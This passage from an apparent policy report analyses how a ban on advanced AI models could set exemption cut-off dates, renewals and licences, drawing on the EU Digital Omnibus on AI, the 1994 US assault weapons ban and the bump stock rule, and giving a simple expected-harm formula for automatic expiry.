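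The dates for high-risk systems show how an exemption can grow when a government postpones a rule. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law moved the start to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those in regulated products. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

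The exemption covers systems already on the market when the rules start, so delaying the rules also postponed the exemption's cut-off date by 16 or 24 months. According to the recitals to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), one lawfully marketed unit exempts every later unit of the same design. A company that sells one copy of a new recruitment system before December 2027 can therefore keep selling unchanged copies to private customers indefinitely.

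Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that, when the Commission proposed the delay, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) questioned whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty. They also recalled that they had already opposed exempting existing systems in 2021. They accepted that some of the reasons for the delay might be at least partly objective, according to a summary by ANSPDCP, Romania's data protection authority.

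An AI ban should specify the release cut-off for exempt models separately from the date the ban takes effect. If the exemption covered every model released before the ban started, lawmakers who postponed the start by a year would also exempt a year's worth of stronger models.

### The assault weapons law of 1994

In September 1994 the United States banned the manufacture, transfer and possession of certain semi-automatic guns, which the law called assault weapons, and of magazines that hold more than ten rounds. People could keep and sell guns and magazines that already existed. This exemption had no end date, but the ban itself was temporary and expired on 13 September 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* (2004).

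The exemption covered about 1.5 million assault weapons that Americans privately owned when Congress passed the ban, as The Washington Times (2004) reported, and at least 25 million large magazines. Importers could also legally bring in magazines made before the ban, and had brought in another 4.8 million by 2000.

In *Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, Koper, Woods and Roth (2004) evaluated the law for the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency. They found that the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by 17% to 72% in the six places they examined. But criminals' use of other guns with large magazines stayed steady or rose through at least the late 1990s. They thought the likely reason was the huge stock of exempt magazines.

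They concluded that the exemptions meant the law took effect only gradually, and that its full effects might not appear for several more years. They could not clearly credit the ban with any of the recent fall in gun violence. They expected renewing it to have a small effect at best, perhaps too small to measure reliably, partly because criminals had seldom used assault weapons even before the ban.

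The evaluation therefore shows that ten years was too short to test a law with such a large exemption, but not that a longer ban would have achieved much. If 3% of the exempt weapons wore out or disappeared each year, about 74% would remain after ten years.

Combining a permanent exemption with a ban that expires would be worse for AI than for goods that wear out, because model files do not. Exempt models could stay in use however long the ban lasted. Once it expired, developers could also start training larger models again, whether or not anyone had solved alignment. Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions only when conditions had improved, for example after alignment researchers had a record of success over several years.

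### The rush before a cut-off date

Gun manufacturers had time to prepare for the 1994 assault weapons ban, and they more than doubled their production of several types that year. AI developers would have a similar incentive if a government announced that it would exempt every model released before a date six months away. They could publish models they would otherwise have tested longer or kept private. A developer might also release a partly trained model to qualify, then try to finish it under the rules for modification.

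A cut-off date no later than the announcement would remove most of this incentive, as it would with a closing registry. British governments often make tax changes apply from the day they announce them, even though Parliament passes the law months later. A developer could still publish a model after the announcement, but the model would not qualify for the exemption.

This would not stop a rush to download. People who heard that a model was about to become illegal could copy it while that was still lawful, and more notice would give them more time. Similarly, Scher and colleagues warn that governments could use extra time to hide chips. They consider giving the largest data centres 10 days to register and the next largest another 30, which would help inspectors to keep up but would also create that risk. Barnett also expects that some governments would stockpile chips if they thought a ban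 was coming.

A government could limit a last-minute rush to download models by setting an earlier deadline for hosting than for use. Hugging Face and similar sites would have to remove the files on the day of the announcement, while businesses that already had the model could keep using it for several months. This would require emergency legislation or an existing legal power, and foreign sites might ignore it. The rush would still be much smaller, since most people get their models from a few well-known sites.

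If a model stayed exempt until 2030 and anyone could download it until then, far more people would have copies when the exemption ended. An exemption that is meant to end should therefore cover only those who already have a copy when it begins.

### People who relied on the law

A government could go further and backdate the cut-off. If it announced a ban on 3 December 2026 and exempted only models released before 1 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro would not qualify, because Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. A 1 July cut-off would also exclude Kimi K3, which people had been using for four months.

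Backdating would let a government exclude the strongest models without testing them, and developers who guessed that a ban was coming would gain nothing by publishing early. But it would be harsh on users who had done nothing wrong. A company that built a product on Kimi K3 in September could not have known about a date the government chose in December.

The American ban on bump stocks, attachments that help a rifle fire rapidly, shows how such a reversal can go wrong. In 2010 the ATF told a manufacturer that its bump stock was not a machine gun, and people bought hundreds of thousands of the devices. After a gunman used bump stocks in the 2017 Las Vegas massacre, the agency reversed its position and gave owners 90 days, until 26 March 2019, to destroy them or hand them in without compensation. In 2024 the Supreme Court struck the rule down because bump stocks did not meet Congress's definition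 of a machine gun. An agency that banned a model after telling people it was legal would be open to a similar challenge, so the legislature should set the cut-off date itself.

Backdating is easiest to justify for a model whose continued use could cause serious harm within months. In other cases, a fairer rule would use the date of the announcement and give people time to switch. A small company might need only a few weeks to replace a chatbot's model, while a hospital might need longer because it has to test a new system on its own records and retrain staff. The government could set a general deadline of perhaps six months and grant extensions to named users who showed they needed them, provided they did not pass the model on.

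### Why expiry dates slip

A long exemption is easier to adopt than a short one but harder to end, because of the growing dependence on AI that Barnett warns about. A ten-year exemption would give people and businesses a decade to build products, train staff and sign contracts around the exempt models. When it expired, people losing their models would know what was at stake for them, but anyone the withdrawal might protect would probably not know it.

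Governments often postpone deadlines like this. The World Health Assembly has repeatedly put off destroying the smallpox stocks, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules six days before they were due to apply. Postponement may have been right in both cases. But if people expect a delay, they will not prepare, and their lack of preparation becomes an argument for another delay. Companies that spent money to meet the original deadline also lose out to competitors that waited.

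A law can make postponement harder without ruling it out. It could allow a single extension of up to six months and require the regulator to publish new test results before granting it. It could also phase out the exemption, beginning with new customers, so that fewer people depend on the model by the final date.

### When should renewal be automatic?

The default should depend on which mistake would do more harm if nobody made a decision. Let *p* be the chance that a model has become dangerous by the renewal date, *H* the harm that withdrawal would have prevented, and *C* the cost of taking away a safe model until somebody restores it. Automatic expiry is better if:

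*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

This is the same as:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

If the harm that expiry would prevent is nine times the harm it would cause, automatic expiry is better once the chance of danger exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as large, the threshold falls to 1%. A regulator could only guess at these numbers, but the formula helps identify the clear cases. For a small model that diagnoses cassava disease, both the chance of danger and the preventable harm are close to zero, so the exemption should renew automatically. Farmers who use it are also unlikely to notice a renewal date or organise an application.

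*H* includes only the harm that withdrawal would prevent. If a single private copy could cause a catastrophe, *H* is less than the full danger. A regulator that discovered such a danger should act at once rather than wait for the expiry date.

| What is up for renewal | If nobody decides | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for a small model far below the threshold | It continues | Its users may be too scattered to apply |
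| Exemption for a model close to the threshold | It ends, after one short extension if tests are unfinished | New methods may have made the model dangerous |
| Licence to hold a withdrawn model | It ends | The holder knows the date and can show why it still needs the model |
| The regulator's power to change thresholds | It continues | A lapse would leave the limits fixed while methods improved |

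EU law already renews one such power automatically. The AI Act lets the European Commission change certain details, including the compute threshold for models with systemic risk, for five years from August 2024. The power then continues for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects at least three months before the end. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before each period ends, and either institution can revoke it at any time.

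Licences, by contrast, should expire unless renewed, because the holder has the strongest reason to remember the deadline and the best evidence of how it uses the model. A two-year licence could require a renewal application six months before the end, with the holder's logs, its security record and a new explanation of why no permitted model would do. If the regulator received a complete application but failed to decide in time, the holder could continue for a few months under the old conditions. If it received no complete application, the holder would have to stop using the model and delete its registered copies under inspectors' supervision.
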